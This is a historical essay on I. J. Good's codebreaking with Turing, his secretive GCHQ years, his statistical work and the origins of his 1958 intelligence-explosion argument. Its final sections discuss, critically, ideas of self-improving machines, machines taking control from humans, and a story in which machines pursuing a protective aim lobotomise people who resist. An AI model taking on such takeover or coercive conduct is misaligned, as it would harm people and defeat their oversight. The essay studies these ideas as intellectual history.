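# I. J. Good's GCHQ career and the origins of the intelligence explosion idea

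## Codebreaking with Turing and computing at Manchester, 1941–1948

Irving John Good (1916–2009), known to friends and colleagues as Jack, was a British mathematician and one of the leading Bayesian statisticians of the second half of the twentieth century. Bayesian statistics treats probability as a degree of belief and gives a rule for revising it in light of new evidence. Good learned to use that rule during the Second World War, when he worked under Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the centre of British codebreaking. He later spent eleven years at Bletchley's peacetime successor, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). Outside statistics, he is known mainly for arguing that a machine cleverer than any human would design still better machines, in what he called an "intelligence explosion".

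Good had trained in pure mathematics. He took his degree at Jesus College, Cambridge, in 1938 and stayed for a doctorate under A. S. Besicovitch and G. H. Hardy, whom Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, counts among the purest of pure mathematicians. He studied fractional dimension, a way of measuring sets of numbers too sparse to have any length. According to MacTutor's online biography *Irving John Good*, an essay on the subject won him a Smith's Prize in 1940, and he received his doctorate the next year. He did no graduate work in statistics, but he had read John Maynard Keynes and some of Harold Jeffreys on probability, which both men treated as a measure of reasonable belief.

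In 1941 Good had a choice of two war jobs. One turned out to be in radar. A chess friend guessed that the other involved secret ciphers, and Good told the statistician David Banks that he had thought this sounded more romantic (Banks, 1996, *A Conversation with I. J. Good*). One of his interviewers for the cipher job was Hugh Alexander, twice British chess champion, against whom he had played rapid games in London before the war. Alexander met him at Bletchley station on 27 May 1941, the day the *Bismarck* sank, and immediately told him that the codebreakers were beginning to break the German naval cipher.

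### Decibans and the naval Enigma

Good joined Hut 8, the section that Turing had set up to attack the German navy's Enigma. Enigma was an electrical cipher machine that scrambled each letter through three rotating wheels. The navy chose its three from a set of eight, which gave 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible wheel orders. Bletchley's machine for testing wheel orders, the Bombe, took about 20 minutes for each, or 112 hours for all of them, and a wrong guess at the text of the message meant starting again. Turing devised Banburismus, a pencil-and-paper method for identifying the right-hand wheel. Knowing that wheel left 42 orders to test, which took a single Bombe about 14 hours.

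Banburismus depended on finding pairs of messages with stretches that the machine had enciphered from the same position. Sale's *Bigrams, Trigrams and Naval Enigma* describes the procedure. Hut 8 punched the messages on long sheets printed in Banbury and slid one sheet along another, looking for places where the same letter stood in both. Letters coincide one time in 26 in unrelated text, but about one time in 17 in text enciphered from the same position, because German naval messages used some letters much more than others. From the alignments that held up, Hut 8 could work out where the right-hand wheel had pushed its neighbour forward, which usually identified the right-hand wheel.

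Chance also produces coincidences, and no Enigma message was longer than about 200 letters, so Turing needed to measure how strongly a given set of coincidences favoured a given alignment. He used what is now called the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds on the hypothesis before the evidence by this factor gives the odds after it. Good later wrote a great deal about the logarithm of the factor, which he called "weight of evidence". Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so a clerk can add up the scores from independent pieces of evidence. Turing expressed these scores in decibans, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor. A factor of 10 is 10 decibans and a factor of 2 is about 3.

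A classified report from 1945, now in print as Good, Michie and Timms (2015), *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park*, illustrates the arithmetic with a penny that comes down heads 20 times running. If the initial odds that the penny is double-headed are 1 in 10,000, the score starts at −40 decibans. Each head is twice as probable from a double-headed coin as from a fair one, so it adds 3 decibans. Twenty heads add 60, which brings the total to +20 decibans, or odds of 100 to 1 that the coin is double-headed.

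By the same calculation, each matching letter between two messages adds 10 log₁₀(26/17), or about 1.8 decibans, in favour of the alignment, and each mismatch subtracts about a tenth of a deciban. Over 200 letters, a correct alignment would score only about 4 decibans on average, far too few to pick it out from the 50 alignments that the naval codebreakers in Hut 8 might have to try for a single pair of messages. Turing therefore gave extra weight to runs of matching letters, which common words produce but chance seldom does.

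Turing had not mentioned Bayes when he explained the method. One morning Good asked him, "Isn't this really Bayes' theorem?" and Turing answered, "I suppose so."

The main attack was already working by then, but Good helped make it faster. When he arrived, the staff were recording scores in decibans to one decimal place. He proposed that they count in half-decibans and round to the nearest whole number, so that a score of 1.8 became a 4. Most scores were then single digits, which were quicker to write and add. Rounding loses some information, so he calculated the average loss in weight of evidence and found that it was small. Fifty years later, he told Banks that the change must have halved the time Banburismus took. This is Good's own estimate, but Zabell accepts it.

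His other improvement concerned how operators told each other where to set their wheels. The sender picked two three-letter groups from a printed book, added two letters of his own, and wrote the eight letters in two rows of four. He then replaced each vertical pair with another pair, using whichever of nine tables was in force that day. Hut 8 had to discover which table that was. Turing's method relied on operators favoring certain groups in the book, such as those at the top of a page. It also required him to estimate the frequency of thousands of rare groups from limited data, and Good later published the solution to this problem. The method became less effective because operators crossed out each group as they used it, so the popular ones ran out.

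On a night shift Good noticed that the operators had favourites when choosing the two extra letters, which they were supposed to pick at random. Only the correct table would turn the enciphered pairs back into letters that showed those preferences, and about twenty messages were enough to identify it. Good tended to play down the discovery, but in 1993 his former colleague Joan Murray wrote to correct him, saying that it had become the regular method of finding the table.

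### Tunny and the 1,271 settings

By the autumn of 1943 Britain and the United States had enough new Bombes to test all the wheel orders directly, so Hut 8 gave up Banburismus. That September Good moved to the Newmanry, a section under the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman that attacked a different machine, the SZ 40/42, which Bletchley called Tunny. The German army used it to encipher teleprinter traffic between its higher headquarters, in messages that could run to thousands of characters.

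A teleprinter sends each character as five on-or-off signals, which can be written as 0s and 1s. Tunny added two more layers of 0s and 1s to these. One came from five "chi" wheels, which advanced with every character, and the other from five "psi" wheels, which sometimes advanced and sometimes stood still. The designers took care that no single psi wheel would leave a detectable pattern, but they overlooked that the psi wheels always moved or paused together. As a result, when a codebreaker added the changes in the first two of the five signals from one character to the next, the psi wheels contributed slightly more of one symbol than the other.

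The chi wheels hid this excess from anyone who did not know their starting positions. The first chi wheel had 41 positions and the second had 31, giving 41 × 31 = 1,271 possible settings. The codebreakers had to find the one setting at which subtracting the chi layer made the excess reappear. At the other 1,270, the result looked like a run of fair coin tosses.

That took far more counting than people could do by hand. The Newmanry's first machine, nicknamed Heath Robinson after the cartoonist who drew absurd contraptions, went wrong so often that the staff could diagnose some of its faults by smell. It was followed by Colossus, an electronic counting machine with about 2,500 valves, built under the Post Office engineer Tom Flowers. Most engineers expected so many valves to fail constantly, and Good also doubted the machine, but Flowers knew that valves were reliable if they were never switched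 off. Good (2004) says in his curriculum vitae that he helped to specify the second version and produced more than half the theory for using the machines. The 1945 report seldom credits individuals, so it neither confirms nor contradicts his claim about the theory, though Zabell thinks it likely that many of the more advanced statistical methods were Good's.

Counting identified the setting with the best score, and someone then had to decide whether it was correct. Zabell works through a typical case, in which the message has 1,080 characters and each digit in the test stream has a 0.55 probability of being a 1 at the correct setting. The score is the number of 1s. A wrong setting should score about 540, with a standard deviation of 16. The best of the 1,271 settings scores 606, four standard deviations above the average for a wrong setting.

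A score that high occurs by chance about once in 30,000 tries. The obvious calculation divides 30,000 by the 1,271 settings, giving odds of 23 to 1 that this setting is correct.

Good and colleagues explained the error in that reasoning under the heading "The statistician's fallacy". The reasoning leaves out how often the correct setting would score that high. Here the correct setting would average 594 and reach 606 only about one time in four, which lowers the odds to a little under 6 to 1. The reasoning also treats a score of exactly 606 as "606 or more", which includes higher scores that would be much stronger evidence.

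The Bayes factor deals with both faults. Each 1 in the stream is 0.55/0.5 = 1.1 times as probable under the correct setting as under chance, and each 0 is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 times as probable. With 606 ones and 474 zeros, the factor is 1.1⁶⁰⁶ × 0.9⁴⁷⁴, or about 2,480. That is 34 decibans in favour of the setting, but the prior odds on any particular setting were 1 to 1,270, or −31 decibans. The total is 3 decibans, or odds of roughly 2 to 1 that the setting is correct.

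If no other setting scores close to 606, the leader's odds rise to about 3 to 1. Zabell checked this with 1,000 simulations, in which the odds averaged 2.97 to 1. The 1945 report gave the odds for a score of four standard deviations with no serious rival as "more like 3 : 1".

About one such setting in 24 would be wrong at odds of 23 to 1, compared with one in four at 3 to 1. The difference mattered because nobody could check a setting by looking at the message, which was still unreadable under the psi layer after the chi layer had been removed. According to Good and colleagues, people in the section's early days tended to persist for some time with any message that scored four standard deviations, because they did not believe the odds could be much below 20 to 1. That was before the deciban reached the section from Hut 8, and Zabell takes it that Good brought it.

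### Go with Turing, and the Manchester computer

Turing had left Hut 8 by this time to work on enciphering speech, but he kept his lodgings at the Crown Inn, three miles from Bletchley Park. Good still visited him there to play Go, which Turing had taught him. Good was soon able to give Turing a handicap of six stones. He attributed this to his experience of chess, which trains a player to follow a tree of moves and replies and to judge the positions at the ends of the branches.

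Good and Turing also discussed whether machines could be intelligent and whether one could play chess. Good gave Banks only a brief account of these conversations and didn't say what either man concluded, so it doesn't support reading his later argument about self-improving machines back into them. But he was discussing machine intelligence with Turing before anyone had built a computer that held its program in its own memory.

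Newman set out to build such a computer after the war. He took the chair of mathematics at Manchester and recruited Good, whose curriculum vitae lists the post as Lecturer in Mathematics and Electronic Computing, 1945–48. Virginia Tech, where Good later taught, says he worked there with Newman, and later Turing, to create the first stored-program computer. But Good said that his main job was lecturing in pure mathematics, with "some responsibility for thinking about the electronic computer", and that he had not done much on the project. He also did not overlap with Turing, whom Newman hired after Good had left.

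Good left about 90 pages of notes. In them he proposed what he called "machine building", which would let users reconstruct the computer's elementary instructions to make a particular program run faster. He thought the idea had come to him by analogy with Colossus, which its users could set up for jobs its designers had not planned. His colleagues ignored it. His foresight was uneven, though. He supposed at the time that one computer would be enough for all the calculations in the British Isles, while Newman, who expected an industry worth millions, was closer to the truth.

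At Manchester, Good also drafted a book on probability, which came out in 1950. He did not much like lecturing, and he was conscientious enough about it to fear that it would take too much time from his research. One student thought he was the worst lecturer in the department, and another thought he was the best. When he left for GCHQ in 1948, Newman replaced him with two mathematicians, Turing and A. H. Stone, which Good sometimes boasted about.

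## The GCHQ years, 1948–1959

Almost nothing about Good's work at GCHQ is public. Zabell, who had many declassified wartime papers to draw on, found essentially no information about this later period. When Banks asked Good in 1993 what kinds of mathematics he had been thinking about at GCHQ, Good answered, "I think it's better that I don't say anything", and then explained why he had left.

He was more willing to explain why he had joined. Besides his dislike of lecturing, he gave Banks two reasons. Cambridge University Press had rejected his book on probability, which discouraged him so much that he did nothing with the manuscript for months. The Cold War was also intensifying, and he thought he could do more good in government service.

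Good had sounded less earnest in the early 1950s. According to Cox (2013), in *Good, Irving John [Jack]*, an entry in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*, he said that if he had gone back to pure mathematics he might have discovered something so important that bad people would do harm with it, whereas his work at GCHQ was "pointless but harmless". He liked this kind of joke, so the remark is poor evidence about the work.

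His curriculum vitae, Virginia Tech's *Good, Irving John* (2004), lists his service on a Ministry of Supply committee on communication theory from 1953 to 1956 and, from 1957, on a government committee on signals and data handling. It also lists a visiting associate professorship at Princeton in the summer of 1955. GCHQ moved from the London suburb of Eastcote to Cheltenham between 1952 and 1954, and by 1956 Good was entertaining visitors there.

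### VENONA and the surviving Colossus

Zabell, citing the historian Stephen Budiansky, reports that Good worked at some point on VENONA, a secret American and British project to read Soviet messages. Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers with a codebook and then added random digits from a pad. Nobody can break this system if the clerks use each page of the pad only once. But the Soviet agency that printed the pads duplicated some pages, probably to keep up with demand. When two messages use the same page, subtracting one from the other cancels the random digits and leaves the difference between the two coded texts, from which a codebreaker can begin to recover both.

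The CIA's *Venona* (1996) credits the cryptologic work to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, and its partners. It reports that about 2,900 translated messages had been released by then. Good's contribution and its dates are unknown.

One of Zabell's footnotes mentions another job from these years, although he calls VENONA the only hint about them. The illustrated history *Colossus* gives a fuller account, quoting a letter from Good. Churchill had ordered the destruction of the Colossi, the wartime counting machines, but GCHQ kept two. Good wrote that he was the first person to use one after the war. He said the NSA dropped a plan to build a special machine, for a purpose he did not name, when he showed that Colossus could do the job. He thought this was one reason for his high standing at the NSA, where people regarded him "as God", according to a friend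 of a friend. The letter is Good's recollection, and the quoted passage gives no date.

According to *Colossus*, GCHQ also used the machines to help make one-time pads for British diplomatic messages. Engineers built a noise generator, code-named Donald Duck, that punched random characters on tape, and Colossus checked the tapes so that staff could discard any that were not random enough. Good published papers in 1953 and 1957 on the serial test, which checks whether every short sequence of digits turns up about equally often. The papers may be related to this work, but nothing in *Colossus* connects him with the tapes, and such tests also had unclassified uses. In 1959 he joined a public discussion of ERNIE, the machine that drew the winning numbers for Britain's Premium Bonds.

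GCHQ also built new machines in these years. *In the footsteps of Colossus* (Lavington, 2006) describes one of the most significant, Oedipus, which GCHQ developed with the companies Elliott and Ferranti. It combined a large semiconductor memory that could be searched by content with a magnetic drum. The paper's abstract does not name Good, though abstracts rarely list staff. This leaves his reported use of Colossus as the only link between him and GCHQ's postwar machines.

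### The book of 1950 and "Rational Decisions"

His public work is much easier to follow. Virginia Tech's *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (2003), with notes by Good, has more than fifty items dated 1949 to 1959. They include a letter-length piece on skin banks in *The Lancet* and a paper on grading chess players.

The most important is *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the book he had drafted at Manchester. The preface dates the first draft to 1946, but his curriculum vitae gives 1947, apart from one section added in 1948. Turing, Newman and Good's closest collaborator in the Newmanry, Donald Michie, read the draft. After Cambridge turned it down, Michie asked Good why he did not send it somewhere else. Good objected that the manuscript was in Manchester and he was in London. Michie told him to take the train there and back the same day, and he did.

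The book brought Bletchley's methods into print without mentioning Bletchley. In its chapter on weight of evidence, Good credited Turing with the deciban but presented the unit as a borrowing from acoustics, where engineers measure sound in decibels. He left out Banbury, the source of the name. He could write freely about sequential analysis, which means weighing evidence as it arrives and stopping once there is enough, because Abraham Wald and George Barnard had already published on it. Wald and Barnard mainly applied it to checking the quality of manufactured goods. Good added that the technique was "clearly not restricted" to that use, and Zabell thinks he had Banburismus in mind.

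Another theorem in Good's book dealt with hypotheses that cover several cases. It applies, for example, when a codebreaker tests a setting on a message of unknown type. Suppose that two-thirds of a station's messages are of one kind and one-third of another. If the message is of the first kind, the evidence is 3 times as probable under the setting being tested as under the alternative. If it is of the second kind, the evidence is 0.6 times as probable. Good proved that the overall Bayes factor is the weighted average of the two, which here is ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 0.6 = 2.2.

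"Rational Decisions" (1952) has no such documented ancestry, and Zabell does not count it among the works with wartime roots. It concerned how to act on probabilities and how to get honest ones from other people. Good proposed paying an adviser according to the logarithm of the probability that he had given to whatever then happened. If the adviser really believes that the chance of rain is p but announces q, he expects to score

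p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is highest when q = p. With natural logarithms, an adviser who believes the chance is 0.8 and says so expects −0.50. If he exaggerates and announces 0.95, he expects −0.64, because the penalty on the dry days outweighs the gain on the wet ones. Good later acknowledged that the meteorologist Glenn Brier had published a similar scheme first, using squares in place of logarithms.

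In the paper, Good also considered someone who cannot settle on a single set of prior probabilities. He suggested choosing the action with the best expected result under the least favourable set that the person would accept. This was an early step towards hierarchical Bayesian methods, in which the prior probabilities are themselves uncertain.

Although his employer was secret, Good argued about statistics in public. L. J. Savage, the leading American Bayesian of the 1950s, visited him in London while writing his own book on the subject. At a lecture in November 1954, Good remarked that objective statistical methods, even those of R. A. Fisher, throw away information. Fisher, the most famous statistician in Britain, was there. He stood up, white-faced, and told Good to keep to what the lecturer had said, and that evening he called him an upstart.

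### Estimating the probability of the unseen

Good's 1953 paper, "The population frequencies of species and the estimation of population parameters", came from the problem of the rare three-letter groups in Hut 8. There were 17,576 possible groups. The obvious estimate of the frequency of a group seen r times in a sample of N is r/N. This estimate gives zero to every group that has not yet appeared, so it must give too much to the others.

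Turing's solution used the number of kinds seen once, twice and so on. If n_r is the number of kinds seen exactly r times, the estimated probability of any one of them is

(r + 1) n_{r+1} / (N n_r).

Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, with 200 species appearing once and 80 appearing twice. The formula gives each species seen once a probability of 2 × 80 / (1,000 × 200) = 0.0008, compared with the obvious estimate of 0.001.

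One way to see why this works is to remove each butterfly from the sample in turn and count how often its species occurs among the other 999. The 80 species seen twice account for 160 butterflies, and when any one of these is removed, the rest of the sample contains its species exactly once. So the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species seen once should be about 160 in 1,000, or 0.16. Dividing that among the 200 such species gives each a probability of 0.0008.

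The same reasoning gives the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species nobody has caught. For 200 of the 1,000 butterflies, the rest of the sample contains no other of the same species, so the chance is about 200/1,000, or 0.2. In general it is n₁/N, which can be calculated without knowing how many unseen species there are. Good pointed out to Banks that this was useful to dictionary makers and language teachers, who could work out how large a vocabulary covers, say, 98% of ordinary text.

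The formula is less reliable for common species. If one species has been seen 30 times and none has been seen 31 times, the formula gives that species a probability of zero. Much of Good's paper was about smoothing the counts to avoid such results. Turing let him publish, and Good wrote that "a very large part of the credit" should go to Turing. Good did not say what the formula had been for. *Biometrika* usually printed an author's affiliation but printed none for Good.

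Good wrote the sequel with George Toulmin in 1956, and the journal again printed no address. They asked how many new kinds a larger sample would reveal. For a second sample as big as the first, their estimate is n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄ and so on. Another joint paper, submitted in 1967, gave Toulmin's address as GCHQ, Cheltenham, so the two men may have been colleagues when they wrote the 1956 paper.

### A faster Fourier transform

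A Fourier transform breaks a series of measurements into waves of different frequencies. The discrete version takes N numbers, x₀ to x_{N−1}, and produces N others:

X_k = Σ x_j e^(−2πijk/N), summed over j from 0 to N − 1.

Each of the N results requires N multiplications, so the direct calculation takes N², or 225 for a series of 15. Good had learned about the discrete transform from Turing during the war, and the Newmanry had used it. His faster method came in 1956, from the statistician Frank Yates's quick procedure for analysing farming experiments in which each treatment is either present or absent. The procedure used repeated additions and subtractions. Good recognised it as a Fourier transform on a table with two entries in every direction, and saw how to extend it to an ordinary series.

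The method works when the length is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 15 = 3 × 5. Each position j in the series equals 5a + 3b, minus 15 if the total is above 14, where a runs from 0 to 2 and b from 0 to 4. Position 7, for example, has a = 2 and b = 4, because 10 + 12 = 22 and 22 − 15 = 7. Each position has a different pair, so the 15 numbers fill a table with three rows and five columns.

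With this labelling, jk/15 equals ak/3 + bk/5, apart from a whole number that makes no difference because it only takes the wave through complete cycles. The exponential therefore splits into two:

e^(−2πijk/15) = e^(−2πiak/3) × e^(−2πibk/5).

The first part depends only on the remainder when k is divided by 3, and the second only on the remainder when k is divided by 5. By the Chinese remainder theorem, those two remainders identify k. The long transform becomes eight short ones. The three of length 5 along the rows take 3 × 25 = 75 multiplications, and the five of length 3 down the columns take 5 × 9 = 45, for a total of 120 instead of 225. The saving grows quickly with length. A series of 1,155 = 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 numbers takes about 30,000 multiplications instead of 1.3 million.

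Good described the method briefly to the American statistician John Tukey in Cheltenham in December 1956 and published it in 1958. In 1965 Tukey and James Cooley published the version that made the fast Fourier transform a standard tool of science and engineering, citing Good's paper. The two methods differ, though Good and Tukey at first thought they were the same. Unlike Good's method, the Cooley–Tukey method can split lengths with repeated factors, such as 1,024 = 2¹⁰, but it requires some extra multiplications between stages that Good's does not.

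Good wrote in his publications list that his paper inspired Cooley and Tukey to rediscover a somewhat different method. Gauss had found a fast method before Good, at least partly anticipating Cooley and Tukey, in work published only after his death. Good missed a chance to make his own version famous when the physicist Richard Garwin came to dinner in September 1957. Garwin talked so enthusiastically about his experiments that Good did not like to change the subject. Garwin later did much to promote the Cooley–Tukey paper, and in 1976 he wrote to Good that he could have publicised Good's method instead if they had discussed it that evening.

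The wartime sources of much of this work are well documented. Good repeatedly acknowledged Turing in his papers, and later explained that he had held the ideas back because wartime secrecy covered everything from punched cards to Markov chains and relaxed only slowly. He also waited until it was clear that Turing's interests lay elsewhere. There is no such evidence of influence from GCHQ. The Fourier method is the most likely candidate by date, because he devised it while working there, but he described arriving at it through Turing and Yates.

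### Leaving GCHQ, and what came out later

Good resigned from GCHQ to take a full professorship at the University of Chicago, then changed his mind for what he called personal reasons. Zabell suggests his mother's illness may have been one. GCHQ had already replaced him, but its scientists were on the payroll of the Royal Naval Scientific Service, so he still had an employer. He moved to the Admiralty Research Laboratory in 1959. He told Banks that he had consulted for IBM for a few weeks between the two jobs. His curriculum vitae dates that work to 1958/59, so he may have resigned some time before his GCHQ employment formally ended.

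He stayed at the Admiralty until 1962, working on a theory of causality in the evenings and at weekends. He then spent two years at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton. Much of his work there was unclassified, but he told Banks that the institute would probably still prefer him not to discuss it, apart from a book on estimating probabilities. From 1964 to 1967 he held a fellowship at Trinity College, Oxford, jointly with the Atlas Computer Laboratory. He did most of his work in college because the laboratory was 16 miles away, along a road he thought dangerous for an inexperienced driver. In 1967 he moved to Virginia.

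By then he had kept quiet about Bletchley for more than twenty years, which made some of his arguments harder to defend. At a 1971 conference that Zabell attended, someone attacked Bayesian methods as theory with no real application, and Good could not reply that they had helped to break German ciphers.

Zabell dates the end of Good's silence to 1976, but Good had already disclosed a wartime machine in a 1970 paper that listed successive generations of computers. One entry described a classified British cryptanalytic machine of 1943 with about 1,000 gas-filled tubes, and named Newman, Michie, Flowers and Good himself, but did not use the name Colossus. Randell (2012) recounts in *A Turing Enigma* how he came across the paper. He told Computer Weekly's *One man's mission to uncover a WWII decryption machine* that it was the first public revelation of the machine that he knew of.

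Randell asked the prime minister, Edward Heath, to declassify the wartime computers, and Heath refused in January 1972. In 1974 the government relaxed its ban on discussing Bletchley's intelligence, and in October 1975 it released photographs of Colossus. On 28 April 1976, in a lecture at the National Physical Laboratory, Good gave his first public account of working at Bletchley. The Cabinet Office cleared the text that June. He described the machines and the people, but said nobody had told him he could discuss the codebreaking methods.

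Good had reason to be careful. Gordon Welchman, who had run the section that attacked the German army and air force Enigma, published a book about it in 1982 without submitting it for review, and lost his security clearance. Good released the statistics gradually. In 1979 he published a short paper on Turing's wartime ideas, which said that the deciban had served in an important classified process called Banburismus but did not explain the process. He did not reveal until 2000 that the formula in his 1953 paper had helped to break the naval Enigma. That year the British government declassified the long report on Tunny that he had helped to write in 1945.

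"A list of properties of Bayes–Turing factors" took even longer to reach the public. Good published it in 1965 in the *NSA Technical Journal*, which circulated inside the agency. The paper was marked "Unclassified", but the public could not get it until 2011, when the NSA released it after an appeal under the Freedom of Information Act. By then, its results had apparently been public for more than thirty years.

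## The explosion argument before 1965

Good published his ideas about intelligent machines long before his codebreaking work appeared in print. On 17 December 1958 he lectured at an IBM research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, and IBM printed the text the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Near the end he argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Many accounts still date the idea to his 1965 paper, including *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical review of the case that AI threatens human survival.

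According to Good's curriculum vitae, his brief consultancy at IBM dealt with information retrieval and the evaluation of the perceptron, a learning machine proposed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The lecture covers both subjects. Its title page lists his affiliation as the Royal Naval Scientific Service, which paid GCHQ's scientists, so the affiliation was accurate but did not reveal that he worked at GCHQ.

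### Judging the perceptron

A programmer in 1958 could define "square" and "circle" exactly on a grid of points and have an ordinary computer apply the definitions. Rosenblatt wanted a machine that would form the two concepts after seeing enough examples of each, as a baby might.

In his design, a grid of sensory points, each either on or off, connects at random to a layer of "association units". Some connections excite a unit and others inhibit it. If x exciting and y inhibiting connections are active, the unit's output is (x − y)v, where v is the unit's value. In the simplest version, each association unit feeds one of two response units. The experimenter shows the machine a shape and chooses which response to reinforce, and this raises the values of the active units that feed it. For example, a unit with a value of 2, three active exciting connections and one active inhibiting connection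 has an output of 4. If reinforcement raises its value to 3, the same shape will then produce an output of 6.

Good thought the evidence that this worked was weak. Rosenblatt had tried to prove that certain perceptrons would come to separate different classes of shape. According to J. W. Backus and W. G. Bouricius, Rosenblatt told a symposium at Britain's National Physical Laboratory that November that his new mathematics superseded the old and was also incorrect. After hearing this from them, Good saw no point in quoting any of the theorems.

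As far as Good knew, nobody had reported the experiments properly. A perceptron could apparently tell whether a shape was in the left or right half of the grid, and it was rumoured to tell squares from circles. Good suggested that after many examples, any new square would probably cover much the same area as one the machine had already seen. If so, the machine need not have learned anything general about squares.

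Good's list of Rosenblatt's main contributions began with the choice of a good name, which had brought publicity and a $100,000 grant. Good also credited him with thinking a lot about inhibition and attempting a mathematical theory. He wanted mathematicians to take up that theory, because simulation alone might require a huge number of experiments. He was equally in favour of programs for logic, geometry, chess and reading handwriting. A colleague had suggested simulating animals with very few neurons, and Good admitted to being "rather shaken by the idea of a large steel lobster wandering about Westchester County".

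His other subject at IBM, information retrieval, gave him an analogy for the brain. Suppose a library describes each document by five index terms and records them on a card with room for 100 holes. It uses thousands of terms, so it cannot reserve a position for each. Under a system called Zatocoding, it assigns each term 13 positions at random and punches the holes for all five terms on the same card. About half the positions end up punched. To find documents on a subject, the librarian pulls out every card with holes in all 13 of that term's positions. An irrelevant card passes this test only about one time in 2¹³, or 8,000. Good calculated the best number of positions per term as approximately

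(1 − 2^(−1/r))N,

where N is the number of positions on a card and r is the number of terms per document.

He thought the brain might economise in the same way, by using each neuron in many concepts and keeping a fair proportion of its neurons active at any time. He considered it very unlikely that the brain used one neuron for each concept. Surgeons could remove part of a person's cortex with little noticeable effect beyond some loss of general intelligence, which suggested that the brain's action was partly statistical. The psychologist Donald Hebb had already proposed that concepts correspond to the activity of large assemblies of neurons, and Good's 1965 paper developed a version of this theory.

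### A hybrid machine in about twenty years

Good expected the best artificial intelligence to combine a general-purpose computer with networks whose connections were at least partly random. The computer would do the parts of thinking that people had completely analysed, and the networks would do the rest. He compared this division to the one between the conscious and unconscious minds. People can recognise a face without being able to draw it, for example, so they can hardly write down the procedure for a programmer.

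Random connections were attractive because they avoided some design problems. A large enough random network would contain every smaller network anyone might need, whereas a planned one might leave out something essential. By 1965, when he published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good had shifted his emphasis towards the networks. He now thought the first such machine would probably "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry", which does not rule out a conventional computer alongside it.

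In the lecture, Good also defined learning in a way that comes close to self-improvement. He proposed that an organisation with an aim learns if experience leads it to change its procedure in a way that tends to improve it. Its method of making those changes is also a procedure, which he called "type II", and it can try to improve that too, and so on upwards. For instance, a chess program might learn from its lost games, and then find a better way of learning from them.

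Such a machine would need to recognise an improvement. If it could tell that it had found a better way to classify its experiences, it could reward itself without waiting for a teacher. Good drew on his statistics to suggest that the simplicity and cogency of a hypothesis should determine its initial probability, and that Bayes' theorem might then give its probability after the evidence. He conceded that nobody had an adequate measure of simplicity, but thought a crude one would be much better than none. He did not connect any of this with the explosion, which he described as one machine designing another.

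Good's forecast for "a really useful" artificial brain was 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1988. The range applied only if such a brain was built within the next 100 years, which Good considered "odds on", meaning more likely than not. The forecast is therefore less confident than it looks, because Good could have held it while believing there was a 40% chance that nobody would succeed before 2058.

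The main argument against success was the number of neurons in the human cortex, which he put at about five billion. Evolution had also worked for a very long time and over a wide area. On the other side, he thought that within ten years electronic components might be a million times as fast as neurons, and also more reliable, small and cheap. Engineers could select intelligently, whereas evolution was blind and wasteful. Programs for general-purpose computers had already had limited success. People could also study conscious thought by introspection, an advantage that a chemist trying to create life did not have.

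### The explosion and the "critical size"

The argument takes up one paragraph. Once engineers build a machine that is good enough, at a cost of, say, $100 million, they can put it to work designing "an even better machine". Good wrote that an explosion "will clearly occur" at this point. He predicted that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

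Despite the word "clearly", Good's argument has a gap. An explosion requires that the second machine be able to design a third, the third a fourth, and so on, without the improvements shrinking to nothing. Good did not argue in the lecture that this would happen. He also did not define "good enough", though the argument seems to require a machine at least as good at design as the people who built it.

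Good recognised that the outcome would depend on what the machines were trying to do, but his equally brief remedy did not explain how to give a machine an aim or how to check that it had the right one. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), which lukeprog (2012) includes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, had already shown how an aim like Good's might go wrong. Williamson's machines have the directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", which they follow by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising anyone who resists.

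In his final paragraph, Good made a separate claim about timing, that a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it was close to a "critical size". If so, years of work would produce little of value, and then a small further increase in size would make the machines very good. The world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. This could happen even if no machine ever designed another, because it depends only on how usefulness increases with size. If both claims were right, people would have very little time to prepare, since the first useful machine might also be nearly good enough to start the explosion.

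This was why Good considered it especially important to simulate intelligence on general-purpose computers. He expected such work to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He did not explain why, but presumably he thought the transition would start earlier, because programs with limited abilities could be useful well before a brain-like machine reached the critical size. He did not consider that the same work might also bring the explosion forward, which would reduce the time gained.

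### Turing, von Neumann and the review of 1951

The fear that machines would supplant people was almost a century old by 1958. Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". In the passage lukeprog quotes, however, it is people who keep improving the machines.

Turing discussed the prospect publicly in 1951. In May and June of that year the BBC broadcast talks by five British computer pioneers, which Jones (2004) describes in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. Douglas Hartree, professor of mathematical physics at Cambridge, opened the series by denying that a machine thinks when it alters its own program. He said it carries out its instructions "literally and blindly", and a programmer must work them all out in advance. Max Newman, Good's former chief, was less sure, because even a program of moderate length could become so complex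 in operation that its author could not predict what it would do.

Turing went further than either of them. He argued that a digital computer can take the place of any other calculating machine, so if the brain is a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. People might give the computer orders without knowing the consequences, and if it then did something interesting they had not anticipated, he was inclined to credit it with originality. He thought programming a machine to think would closely resemble teaching.

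In another text from 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing wrote that once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. This conclusion is very close to Good's, but Turing reached it by a different argument. According to lukeprog, Turing described how intelligent computers might learn and improve their abilities. The passage quoted in the timeline does not mention a machine designing its successor.

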